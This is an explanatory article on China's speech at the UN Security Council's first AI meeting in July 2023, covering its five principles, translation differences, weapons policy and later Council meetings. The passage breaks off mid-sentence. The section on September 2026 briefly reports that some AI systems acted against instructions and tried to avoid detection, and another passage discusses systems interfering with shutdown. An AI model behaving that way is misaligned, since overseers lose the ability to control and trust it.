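# China's statement at the UN Security Council's first meeting on artificial intelligence, 18 July 2023

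## What was the meeting, and what did China say at it?

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, set out five principles for governing the technology. He asked that people keep control of AI and opposed its use to seek "military hegemony". He also accused "certain developed countries", without naming any, of pursuing "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' technological development. Three months later China published a fuller statement of principles, the Global AI Governance Initiative.

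The Security Council is the UN body responsible for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats and can veto its resolutions; the other ten members serve two-year terms. Zhang headed China's mission to the UN as its permanent representative from 2019 to 2024. Fu Cong succeeded him, and *China's envoy* (Minlu Zhang, 2024) quotes Fu in that role at a later Council meeting on AI.

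### Why Britain called it, and who spoke

The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the president chooses much of the programme. Britain was president in July 2023. Its ambassador, Barbara Woodward, made the case for the meeting in a concept note attached to her *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023). She wrote that AI might help the UN spot conflicts early and monitor ceasefires in real time, but might also help people mount cyberattacks, spread disinformation and design weapons of mass destruction. She asked members how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts worse.

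Britain also had a summit to promote. On 7 June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that it would host the first major summit on AI safety later that year. The *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) from Security Council Report, an organisation independent of the UN that follows the Council's work, suggested that the meeting was part of the same campaign. It listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kai-Fu Lee of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures as the expected outside speakers, but Britain instead brought Jack Clark, co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

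James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, opened the meeting at 10.05 a.m., and Woodward later took over as chair, according to the UN's verbatim record, *9381st meeting* (UN Security Council, 2023). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first and welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. Clark complained that there were no standards yet for testing the most advanced systems, which left governments knowing less than the companies they were supposed to regulate. Zeng warned of human extinction and proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI. He described all this as his "personal view", so his warnings are poor evidence of what the Chinese government thought.

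The fifteen members then made their statements, ministers before ambassadors. Zhang spoke fifth, directly before Jeffrey DeLaurentis of the United States. The meeting ended at 12.15 p.m. without adopting any text. Security Council Report had written in its forecast that "no outcome is anticipated".

Several members doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI. Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia said the choice of the Council Chamber "was not obvious to us" and called the link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial". Brazil's ambassador preferred the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, and warned against treating AI too much as a security matter. Ghana's ambassador also wanted the wider membership to draw up the rules. Zhang raised no such objection, which put China closer to Britain than to Russia on this point. He wanted the UN to coordinate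 work on AI and developing countries to take a full part in it, but he also suggested that the Council study how AI affects conflicts.

The meeting was a briefing, as Woodward's letter announced, though accounts sometimes call it an open debate. At a briefing, invited speakers inform the Council and its members respond. In an open debate, states outside the Council may speak too, and in July 2023 none did. The confusion is understandable because Guterres thanked Britain for convening the Council's first "debate" on AI, and China Daily (2023), relaying the China News Service, described the Council's "first open meeting" on the subject. "Open" there probably meant only that the public could watch. The Council held another briefing in December 2024, and the headline of the United Nations' summary, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, again described it as a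 debate. The Council did hold a high-level open debate on AI in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, its organisers wanted a platform where UN member states could exchange views.

### The statement in order

Zhang began by saying that AI was bringing gains in research, health care, autonomous driving and decision-making, but also raising worries about privacy, false information, inequality and jobs. He said misuse by terrorists or extremists would be a significant threat to international peace. He called AI a "double-edged sword" and said whether it does good or evil depends on how people use it, regulate it and weigh development against security. He said countries should therefore work out guiding principles together, with the UN in a "central coordinating role".

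He then offered five "preliminary observations". China Daily reported them as "China's five principles for AI governance", the name still used for them. The table gives the UN's English wording for each, with the Chinese term and its literal meaning.

| UN English record | Chinese original | What Zhang asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics first | *lunli xianxing*, "ethics goes first" | Countries should build norms and laws on a people-centred approach and "AI for good", each in line with its own national conditions. |
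| Safety and controllability | *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable" | The international community should prepare for risks, test AI throughout its life cycle and keep the ability to halt it. |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | *gongping puhui*, "fair and of benefit to all" | Developing countries should have equal access to AI and more say over it, free of the barriers that states seeking technological hegemony put up. |
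| Openness and inclusiveness | *baorong kaifang*, "inclusive and open" | Scientists, companies and governments should cooperate across borders, without exclusive clubs or "decoupling", the cutting of economic and technical ties. |
| Peaceful utilization | *heping liyong*, "peaceful use" | States should direct AI towards development and should not use it to seek military hegemony or to violate the sovereignty of others. |

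The word "inclusiveness" appears twice in the English, which makes two of the principles look nearly the same, but the Chinese uses different words. *Puhui* is about who gets the benefits, and under that principle Zhang discussed poor countries' access to the technology. *Baorong* is about who may take part, and there he discussed research and trade across borders.

Most of the principles are broad enough for any government to accept. The exceptions are the complaints about hegemony and exclusive clubs, and the clause on national conditions, which leaves each state free to regulate AI in its own way. Zhang placed that clause inside the principle on ethics, so his appeal for common ethical standards also limited how far they could bind China.

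### China's account of its own record

Zhang ended his speech by defending China's conduct, which he tied to the "community of a shared future for humankind", President Xi Jinping's phrase for the world order that China says it wants. At home, he said, China had issued a national AI plan in 2017 and had kept improving its laws, ethical norms and safety monitoring. Abroad, it had held a meeting on emerging technologies in 2021 and submitted two position papers to UN forums, one on military uses of AI and one on its ethics. In February 2023 it had also issued a concept paper on the Global Security Initiative, Xi's proposal for international security, in which it offered more exchanges with other countries on governing the security of AI.

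Zhang cited the basic principles of the 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the UN's English record mistranslates as six items: "technology, leadership, systemic layout, market leadership, open sources and openness". The Chinese edition of the record, the UN Security Council's *第九三八一次会议* (2023), lists four: development led by science and technology (*keji yinling*), systematic planning (*xitong buju*), a dominant role for the market (*shichang zhudao*), and open source and openness (*kaiyuan kaifang*). The translators split the first and last of these in two. The four principles are guidelines for building an industry. They support Zhang's claim that China favours openness, but they are much weaker support for a claim about caution, since none of them concerns risk or restraint.

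His boldest claim was that China, by hosting the 2021 meeting during its Council presidency, had brought "emerging technologies such as AI to the Council's attention for the first time". In the slightly stronger Chinese wording, China had moved the Council to *focus* on such questions for the first time.

This was an Arria-formula meeting, named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who started the practice in 1992. One or more Council members invite the others to an informal discussion, often with outside experts. It is not an official Council meeting, and participants cannot take decisions in the Council's name. The format suits subjects that the Council is not ready to put on its formal agenda.

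China organised the May 2021 meeting with Kenya and Mexico, then members of the Council, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Zhang mentioned neither country. The claim to have been first is better supported. The formal meetings on related subjects that Security Council Report lists, on cybersecurity, on technology in peacekeeping and on technology and security, all took place later. The Council had already dealt with new technology, though. Ecuador's ambassador reminded the July 2023 meeting that in March 2020 his country had co-sponsored resolution 2518, which supported wider use of new technologies to keep peacekeepers informed of dangers around them.

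So China can fairly say that, with two partners, it helped bring AI before the Council's members in an informal setting two years before Britain did. This is consistent with Britain's claim to have held the first formal meeting.

### Three versions of the speech

Zhang spoke in Chinese, so the Chinese edition of the verbatim record has his original words and the English edition is a translation. The UN accepts corrections only to the text in the original language, so the Chinese text is the one to use in any dispute about what he said.

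Another English version is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents maintained by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The archive's editors label the text, Zhang's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), an "unofficial copy" and link it to an official source. It reads like a delegation's own translation, with the courtesies to the president included and a few slips, such as calling Jack Clark a professor. China's mission to the UN probably wrote it, but this is unconfirmed.

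The best evidence comes from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, whose report China Daily published the next morning as *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023). Xinhua quoted the attack on technological hegemony in the same English as the AGORA text, including the singular "a certain developed country", where the UN record has the plural. Xinhua and AGORA must have drawn on a common source, most likely China's UN mission.

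The UN's translators seem to have had that text too, since whole sentences of their version match it word for word. The two English versions are not independent, so their agreement does not show that both are right. Both, for instance, use "inclusiveness" for two different Chinese words. The UN version is sometimes worse. The AGORA text correctly has Zhang supporting developing countries in taking part in AI governance and "making their own contributions", but in the UN record China only "appreciate[s] their contributions".

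Quotations from Zhang in the sections below follow the UN's English record, with the Chinese added wherever the versions differ in substance.

### How the press covered it

Under his principle on ethics, Zhang warned against letting AI become a *tuojiang de yema*, a wild horse that has slipped its reins. Most newspaper readers outside China encountered the speech through this image. Reuters put "runaway horse" in the first sentence of its story, next to the American warning against using AI to censor or repress people, and the South China Morning Post used the phrase in its headline, *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’*.

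The Reuters reporter probably worked from the live interpretation, because the story quotes Zhang as saying "good or bad, good or evil". The Chinese has both pairs, while the UN record and the AGORA text keep only the second. The story quoted him carefully but covered only part of the speech. The version in Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* includes the horse, the double-edged sword and China's support for the UN's role, but nothing about hegemony of either kind, weapons or the ability to halt an AI system. The UN's own press release, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, included the 2017 plan but also left out the accusation and everything Zhang had said about armed forces. Readers of either account would have taken the speech for a general call for caution, with no accusation in it.

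Chinese state media varied in their coverage. The broadcaster CGTN (2023) opened with China's support for the UN's coordinating role, and Global Times' *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future* opened with Xi's slogan. Xinhua gave the fullest account of the three. It reported the attack on technological hegemony at length, along with the opposition to military hegemony and the call for a "stop button". It left out the horse metaphor and softened one phrase, writing that machines must not "autonomously cause harm" where Zhang had spoken of machines killing people.

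## What did China mean by people-centred AI under human control?

Zhang did not define "people-centred" or "AI for good", the two standards in his principle on ethics, so readers must infer their meaning from the rest of the speech, China's other statements and Chinese law.

### The two ethical standards

Zhang's image of a runaway horse, which caught the attention of the press, was part of a longer argument. He said the effects of AI "may exceed human cognitive boundaries", meaning that people may fail to foresee them. He therefore wanted norms and laws to be based on *yi ren wei ben* ("people-centred") and *zhineng xiang shan* ("AI for good").

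In the UN Security Council's Chinese record, the two principles are meant to regulate the *direction* of AI's development. The English record omits "direction". The omission matters a little, because Zhang was describing where the technology as a whole should head. He offered no test of whether a particular product is acceptable, and nothing that a person harmed by AI could invoke.

Most of this came from the position paper on AI ethics that China had submitted to a UN arms-control meeting in November 2022. The paper paired the two phrases and asked governments to put ethics first. It went further than Zhang in asking governments to make researchers keep AI under human control at all times, and to respect the "legitimate rights and interests" of different groups, a mention of rights that Zhang left out.

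He kept the paper's clause on national conditions, which covers a country's stage of development and its "social and cultural characteristics". Allowing for stage of development is easy to defend, because a country with no AI industry needs different rules from one with several leading companies. The United Arab Emirates told the same meeting that emerging countries needed "flexibility and agile regulation". Allowing for social and cultural characteristics is harder to defend, since a government can cite culture to excuse almost any use of AI on its own population.

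### "People-centred" and "human-centric"

Japan's minister, Takei, had told the Council earlier that morning that AI must be "human-centric". By this he meant that its development should be consistent with democratic values and fundamental human rights. "AI should not be ...", he added.

Zhang's "people-centred" and Takei's "human-centric" are the same phrase in the Chinese record, because the UN's translators also used *yi ren wei ben* for Takei's term. Zhang and Takei disagreed about what the phrase requires. Takei treated the state as a possible source of harm and wanted the law to restrain it, while Zhang gave the state the job of steering AI towards good ends and said nothing about restraining it.

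DeLaurentis of the United States said, without naming any country, that no state should use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". Guterres had already relayed the UN human rights chief's alarm about "new levels of authoritarian surveillance", and Britain, Brazil, Switzerland and Ghana also raised human rights. Mozambique cited the privacy article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty China signed in 1998 but has not ratified.

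Zhang did not mention human rights, but he did list data privacy and social inequality among the worries that AI was causing. He presented them as side effects of the technology's spread, and the only deliberate abusers he named in that passage were terrorists and extremists.

The main criticism of China's phrase is that it gives a person no protection against the state if the state decides what serves the people. China's own interim measures on generative AI, which the government published five days before the Council met, show the problem. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion of state power. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown is doing what Chinese regulators expect, and is also an example of what DeLaurentis condemned.

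The criticism is weaker when applied to companies. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and refuse decisions made by machine alone. The law binds state bodies more loosely, since they need not tell people that they are processing their data if notifying them would interfere with official duties.

Chinese diplomats usually reply in terms of development and sovereignty. In December 2024, Fu Cong told the Council that China opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" because they keep developing countries from using new technology on equal terms, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu argued that AI governance should rest on "sovereign equality" and secure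 every country's right to develop AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). When Fu promised a "people-centered approach" in May 2026, in remarks that Fudan University reported, he was talking about helping other countries build AI capacity.

This reply has some merit, since a guarantee of privacy is of little use to someone whose country cannot get the technology at all. But it addresses a different complaint, because sovereign equality protects states from one another. A country can have full access to AI while its police use it against dissidents.

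At an open debate of the Council on 24 November 2026, Fu asked all states to adhere to *yi renmin wei zhongxin*, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. This phrase is also translated as "people-centred", but *ren* in Zhang's phrase means human beings, while *renmin* means "the people" as a political body, in whose name the Communist Party governs. The newer phrase is standard in Chinese domestic politics and is further from Takei's meaning than Zhang's was, although one report of one speech does not prove a change of policy.

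### What "safe and controllable" asked for

Zhang's second principle was more practical. He wanted the international community to become more aware of risks and to set up ways to warn of them and respond. He also wanted it to ensure that "risks beyond human control" did not occur and that machines did not kill autonomously.

The phrase about control could mean preventing an AI system from escaping the people operating it, or preventing a disaster that nobody can contain, such as an epidemic that terrorists start with the help of AI. Zhang did not say which he meant. In the Chinese text, as in the English, the risks must stay within human control. The 2022 paper more directly called for AI itself to stay under human control.

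He also called for testing over "the entire life cycle" of AI. Both English versions use "detection and evaluation", but the Chinese *jiance* is better translated here as "testing". Testing over the life cycle means examining a system during design and training, before release, and for as long as people use it. Earlier in the meeting, Clark had explained that this is needed because a deployed system may show "subtle problems" that its developers missed.

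Clark had also warned that regulation would fail if it began with "grand policy ideas" and had no measurements to support them. Zhang's list is open to that objection because he did not say what the tests should measure, what result should count as a failure, or who would see the results.

His last demand was that "leading technology enterprises" make clear who is responsible for their systems, set up ways of holding those people to account, and avoid developing or using technology that might have serious negative consequences. He did not propose giving any outside body the power to check that they did. The ambassador asked for less supervision than Clark, the company co-founder, who wanted governments to be able to test the systems themselves.

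### A stop key or a pause button?

Zhang's strongest demand in the passage, made between his points on testing and company responsibility, was that humans must be able to press the *tingzhi jian* at critical moments. *Tingzhi* means "stop" and *jian* is a key or button. The AGORA copy of Zhang's remarks has "stop button", but the UN Security Council's English record has "pause button". "Stop" is the better translation, because Chinese has a separate and very common word for pausing, *zanting*, which he did not use.

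The difference mattered in July 2023. Zhang was asking for the ability to shut AI down in an emergency, which is compatible with developing it as fast as possible until then. A reader of the UN's English could easily think he supported something like the pause proposed four months earlier by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Its open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

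To stop a system, a developer has to be able to cut off its computing power, cancel its access to other services and find every running copy, and has to know that the system will not interfere with the shutdown. This is feasible when the model runs only on the developer's own machines, but close to impossible once the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running it. China encourages such open releases. Zhang praised "open source" in the same speech, but he did not explain how to reconcile it with a stop key, and the UN record contains no explanation either.

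A developer that pauses a training run saves the run's state and needs a condition for restarting it. For a whole industry to pause, somebody has to decide which systems are powerful enough to be covered, and rivals have to be able to check that the others have stopped. A government would need the legal power to order the pause and some knowledge of who is training what, and where. A pause between countries would require inspectors or a technical substitute for them.

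Stopping systems across borders would raise many of the same problems, and Zhang addressed none of them. He did not specify a mechanism, an inspector or the threshold at which a moment becomes "critical". He also did not say who should press the key. His word *renlei*, "humankind", could mean a company's engineers, a national regulator or the UN.

### Yi Zeng's warning

Yi Zeng, the other Chinese speaker that day, was much more specific about what might go wrong. He told the Council that today's AI systems only seem intelligent and have no real understanding, so people should never trust them to replace human decisions. He wanted human control of weapons to be "adequate, effective and responsible", and said it would fall short if, for example, an operator was too overloaded with information to exercise judgement.

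He warned that AI could cause human extinction in the near term because people have found no way to protect themselves from an AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the long term, he said, nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one "may take decades".

Zhang thanked both briefers for their insights but did not mention extinction or superintelligence. He also did not back Zeng's idea of a working group; the Council study he suggested involved no new body.

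Zeng spoke in English of "a shared future for all". The Chinese record translates this as *renlei mingyun gongtongti*, the set phrase for Xi's "community of a shared future for humankind", which makes Zeng sound more official than he did in English. He may have had the slogan in mind, but he did not use its usual English form.

### Which demands became law in China

Clark had listed China's new generative AI rules among the policies that encouraged him, because they relied on testing. The rules, which came into force on 15 August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The company is also legally responsible for what the service generates. These duties match two of Zhang's demands, for testing and for named responsibility.

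The testing mostly covers content. A technical document of February 2024, which guides the assessments, calls for companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of core socialist values. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025. The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover the whole life cycle that Zhang had spoken of.

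The measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report the matter. But they do not require a company to prove that it could shut down a model that was acting against its operators' wishes.

Some ethics requirements also became binding in December 2023, when trial rules took effect. Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research must have an ethics committee, and outside experts must review some projects a second time, including work on highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger safety or health.

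Chinese policy has addressed loss of control over AI mainly through advice. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, treats it as a serious risk and recommends that people keep final control, but the framework is not binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but it does not require a stop key either. The stop key, Zhang's most striking demand, is therefore the one these rules support least.

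### The Council returns to the subject in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, France, then president of the Council, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Loss of control, which Zhang had mentioned in half a sentence in 2023, was now a main subject. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said "The dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

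Bengio told members that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI.

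Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He proposed that companies build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted common tests for loss of control and a way for states to verify one another's commitments. These proposals provide some of the thresholds and checks that Zhang had left out. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, by contrast cautioned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

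Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected new global governance structures. He said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting described this as a refusal to press the *zanting jian*, the pause key. His position does not directly contradict Zhang's 2023 demand, because Kratsios opposed pausing AI's development, while Zhang had asked for the power to switch the technology off.

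Fu Cong spoke for China. According to the fullest account, a Xinhua report that the news site Southeast Net republished, he called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against risks from AI itself or its use. He wanted humans to keep the final decision, but said so in a passage on military AI. Neither this report nor the shorter account from the state broadcaster CCTV in Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) contains a demand for the ability to stop or pause AI.

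Both are summaries, and CCTV's includes an accusation of "digital hegemony" that Xinhua's leaves out, so Fu may have mentioned a stop key without either outlet reporting it. He probably did not, since Xinhua reported the same demand in 2023.

Two months later, in the open debate of November 2026, Fu said that AI must always remain under human control and called safety and controllability a bottom line. This wording was close to the 2022 paper's and clearer than Zhang's "risks beyond human control". Xinhua's English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), kept Fu's passage on sovereignty and interference in internal affairs but cut the sentence on human control.

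## What did China ask of armed forces, and what did it leave out?

Zhang spoke about weapons under two of his principles. Under the one on safety, he said the international community had to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", according to the UN Security Council's English record. Under the last, on peaceful use, he said AI might bring major changes to warfare and asked every country to keep "a responsible defence policy". He wanted countries to oppose any use of AI to gain military hegemony or to violate another state's sovereignty and territorial integrity, and to avoid the abuse, "unintentional misuse" and malicious use of AI weapons.

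The last three terms are clearer in the UN Security Council's Chinese record: *lanyong* is improper or excessive use, *wuyong* is use by mistake, and *eyong* is use for evil ends. The AGORA copy of the speech has "intentional misuse" for *eyong*, which is too weak, because a commander can knowingly use a weapon in a way its designers never intended without evil intent.

Zhang's demand about machine killing was the strictest, because he wanted states to *ensure* the result, but only to *oppose* hegemony and *avoid* misuse. It was also vague. If a soldier launches a drone that then finds and attacks a target nobody has approved, most people would say that the machine killed autonomously. China's arms-control diplomats had taken a different view a year earlier, in a paper that would leave many such drones legal.

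The demands about hegemony and sovereignty concern a state's purposes, and governments nearly always describe their own purposes as defensive. Zhang did not mention Taiwan, but China counts it as its territory, so by China's own reading the clause on territorial integrity would forbid other states to use AI to support the island's independence but would not stop China from using AI there.

He made a modest request for a Council study, saying the Council "could" carry one out and add to the UN's tools for keeping peace. The Council has since taken a small step in that direction. A new informal group of experts on technology and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

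### What others asked for that morning

Zhang did not call for a treaty banning autonomous weapons or for any limit on developing AI weapons. He also did not mention nuclear weapons or international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war and restricts how armies fight.

Guterres had raised most of this at the start of the meeting. He wanted states to finish negotiating a binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that armies cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. He also wanted them to agree that people must never give up control of nuclear weapons. Zhang replied that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study", but did not say which.

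Yi Zeng had also told the Council that humans should always keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. China's official statement did not address the subject, and it is hard to attribute that to nobody having raised it.

Brazil's ambassador asked for "meaningful human control" and quoted a principle, approved by states in 2019, that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. He wanted rules on autonomous weapons soon and a "very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. Ecuador's ambassador went further, rejecting any militarisation of AI. He called for a binding legal framework and a ban on autonomous weapons wherever states could not guarantee enough human control.

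The US position was closer to China's than to any of these, since DeLaurentis did not ask for a treaty either. He promoted a political declaration on military AI that Washington had published in February 2023. It calls on states to keep military AI within international law, make its use accountable to a human chain of command, and reduce unintended bias and accidents. The declaration is not legally binding and bans no weapons. The version current in July 2023 also called on states to keep humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped that clause from the final text in November. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China has not.

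### What China had already put on paper

Zhang referred the Council to a paper on military AI that China had submitted in December 2021 to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Much of what Zhang said about armed forces comes from a 2021 paper by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. In it, China opposed using AI to start wars or pursue hegemony, and asked major powers in particular not to seek "absolute military advantage". Zhang left out the paper's demands that states make sure new weapons comply with humanitarian law, keep those weapons under human control, and be able to suspend them at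 any time. He also left out its demand that a human being always bear the final responsibility.

The paper therefore fills the speech's gap on humanitarian law and touches on another. In it, China asked for "self-restraint" in research and development and warned against the premature use of technology that might have serious consequences. But it set no limit, and it assumed that countries would go on "developing advanced weapon systems". It did not propose a ban on autonomous weapons or mention nuclear command.

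*China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (The Next Web, 2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish". The headline is right, but the insult is unfair, because the requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is concrete enough for engineers to test.

### The "unacceptable" weapon

China submitted its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* to the convention's expert group in August 2022. The paper proposed sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. It listed five traits of an unacceptable weapon.

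The table applies them to a drone that picks and attacks its own targets but that its operator can recall.

| Trait | China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries a sufficient lethal charge and the means to use it. | Yes. |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task. | No, if an operator supervises the flight. |
| Impossibility of termination | Once the weapon has started, nobody has a way to stop it. | No. The operator can recall it. |
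| Indiscriminate killing | The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. | No, if it attacks only, say, armoured vehicles. |
| Evolution | The weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. | No, if its software stays fixed. |

China proposed that states consider a legal ban on weapons with all five traits. The drone clearly has only one, so the ban would not cover it, even though no human decides on each attack. The recall button is enough to exempt it. By the same logic, the stop key that Zhang demanded in 2023 would exempt any weapon, no matter how freely it selected human targets.

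The drone could well meet China's conditions, which are that the weapon stays under human control, that people can suspend it at any time, and that it complies with three rules of humanitarian law: distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain) and precaution (take feasible steps to spare civilians). Each country would decide on its own safeguards. But the power to recall a drone is of little use to an operator who does not know which target it has chosen, or who has only two seconds to react. China did not require that operators have this information or enough time to act.

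If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer supervise or recall the drone, so it arguably has three of the five traits. It is still neither indiscriminate nor evolving, so the ban does not apply. But it no longer meets the conditions for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. China left such cases undecided, and they may be common, since jamming is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone.

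The fourth trait narrows China's ban further, so that it would cover only weapons that are already illegal. Humanitarian law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which China suggested as a model, is also limited. States adopted it in 1995, and it prohibits the use and transfer of such lasers but not their development. When China first listed the five traits in 2018, its delegation likewise said that the ban it wanted would cover only the use of fully autonomous weapons.

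### Is the definition too narrow?

Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has drawn "a remarkably narrow line". By requiring all five traits at once, he writes, China leaves out many of the systems it is developing, some of which could still fail to tell civilians from combatants. He adds that when a weapon operates mostly on its own under loose supervision, it becomes harder to say who is to blame for an unlawful attack. China is obliged to review the legality of its new weapons, but it discloses little about how it does so.

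China has a clear interest in keeping these programmes unrestricted. In September 2025 the Chinese army paraded unmanned combat aircraft and armed robot "wolves" through Beijing. The parade did not show how autonomous these machines are, but none would need to be made much less autonomous to fall outside a ban on China's terms.

According to an interview study quoted in the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, members of China's delegation did not think the definition was narrow, because they expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in the United States. The ban on blinding lasers gives this argument some support, because states agreed to it before any army had used the weapons widely, and a ban is easier to agree on when nobody has much to give up. But the argument does not explain why a weapon must have all five traits to be banned.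 The American weapon the delegates feared, with no human oversight, would still be legal under China's test if it chose its targets carefully or could not learn.

China argued in the 2022 paper that autonomy in one part of an attack does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban might weaken countries' "legitimate defense capabilities". It also said military AI should help to reduce casualties and protect civilians. This is a serious argument for regulating some autonomous weapons instead of banning them all, and other governments accept it. In the same talks, seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing only lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*.

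The Europeans would probably also have permitted the drone with the working recall button. Unlike China, they would have banned weapons that nobody can control without also requiring proof that the weapon was indiscriminate and could evolve. China's ban has five conditions to Guterres's two, and each extra condition exempts more weapons.

### Summits, votes and nuclear weapons

China's record at international summits on responsible military AI is mixed. At the first, which the Netherlands held in The Hague in February 2023, five months before Zhang spoke, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a "call to action". At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint. China sent a delegation but did not sign. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed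 a set of principles, but China and the United States did not.

None of these three documents was binding, so China broke no promise by declining to sign two of them. But its description of itself as a leader in governing military AI is harder to accept because it backed only the vaguest of the three.

China has abstained on the General Assembly's main calls for action on autonomous weapons. On 1 November 2023, less than four months after the speech, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5. China was one of eight countries that abstained, while the United States voted in favour. On 6 November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution urging the expert group to complete the elements of a possible agreement. China abstained again, and the United States joined Russia in voting against, according to the Lieber Institute article.

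A few weeks before the 2025 vote, China told the committee that it supported negotiating a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", meaning that states should first agree on what an autonomous weapon is and what a treaty would cover. Treaty negotiators usually settle definitions during negotiations, though it is reasonable to want them earlier. In a body that works by consensus, requiring definitions first lets one government delay negotiations indefinitely by withholding its agreement.

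China later filled the gap that Zhang had left on nuclear weapons. When President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The statement is the clearest restraint on military AI that China has accepted since the speech, though it is not a treaty and has no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country may still use AI to analyse radar and satellite data for signs of an attack, and a false alarm could lead a human leader to order a nuclear strike.

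### The talks that ended in November 2026

Guterres repeated his demand for a treaty at the Council's open debate in September 2025, asking for it to be concluded "by next year". The last real chance to meet that deadline came at the weapons convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft treaty that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee suggested spreading the work over two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally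 binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

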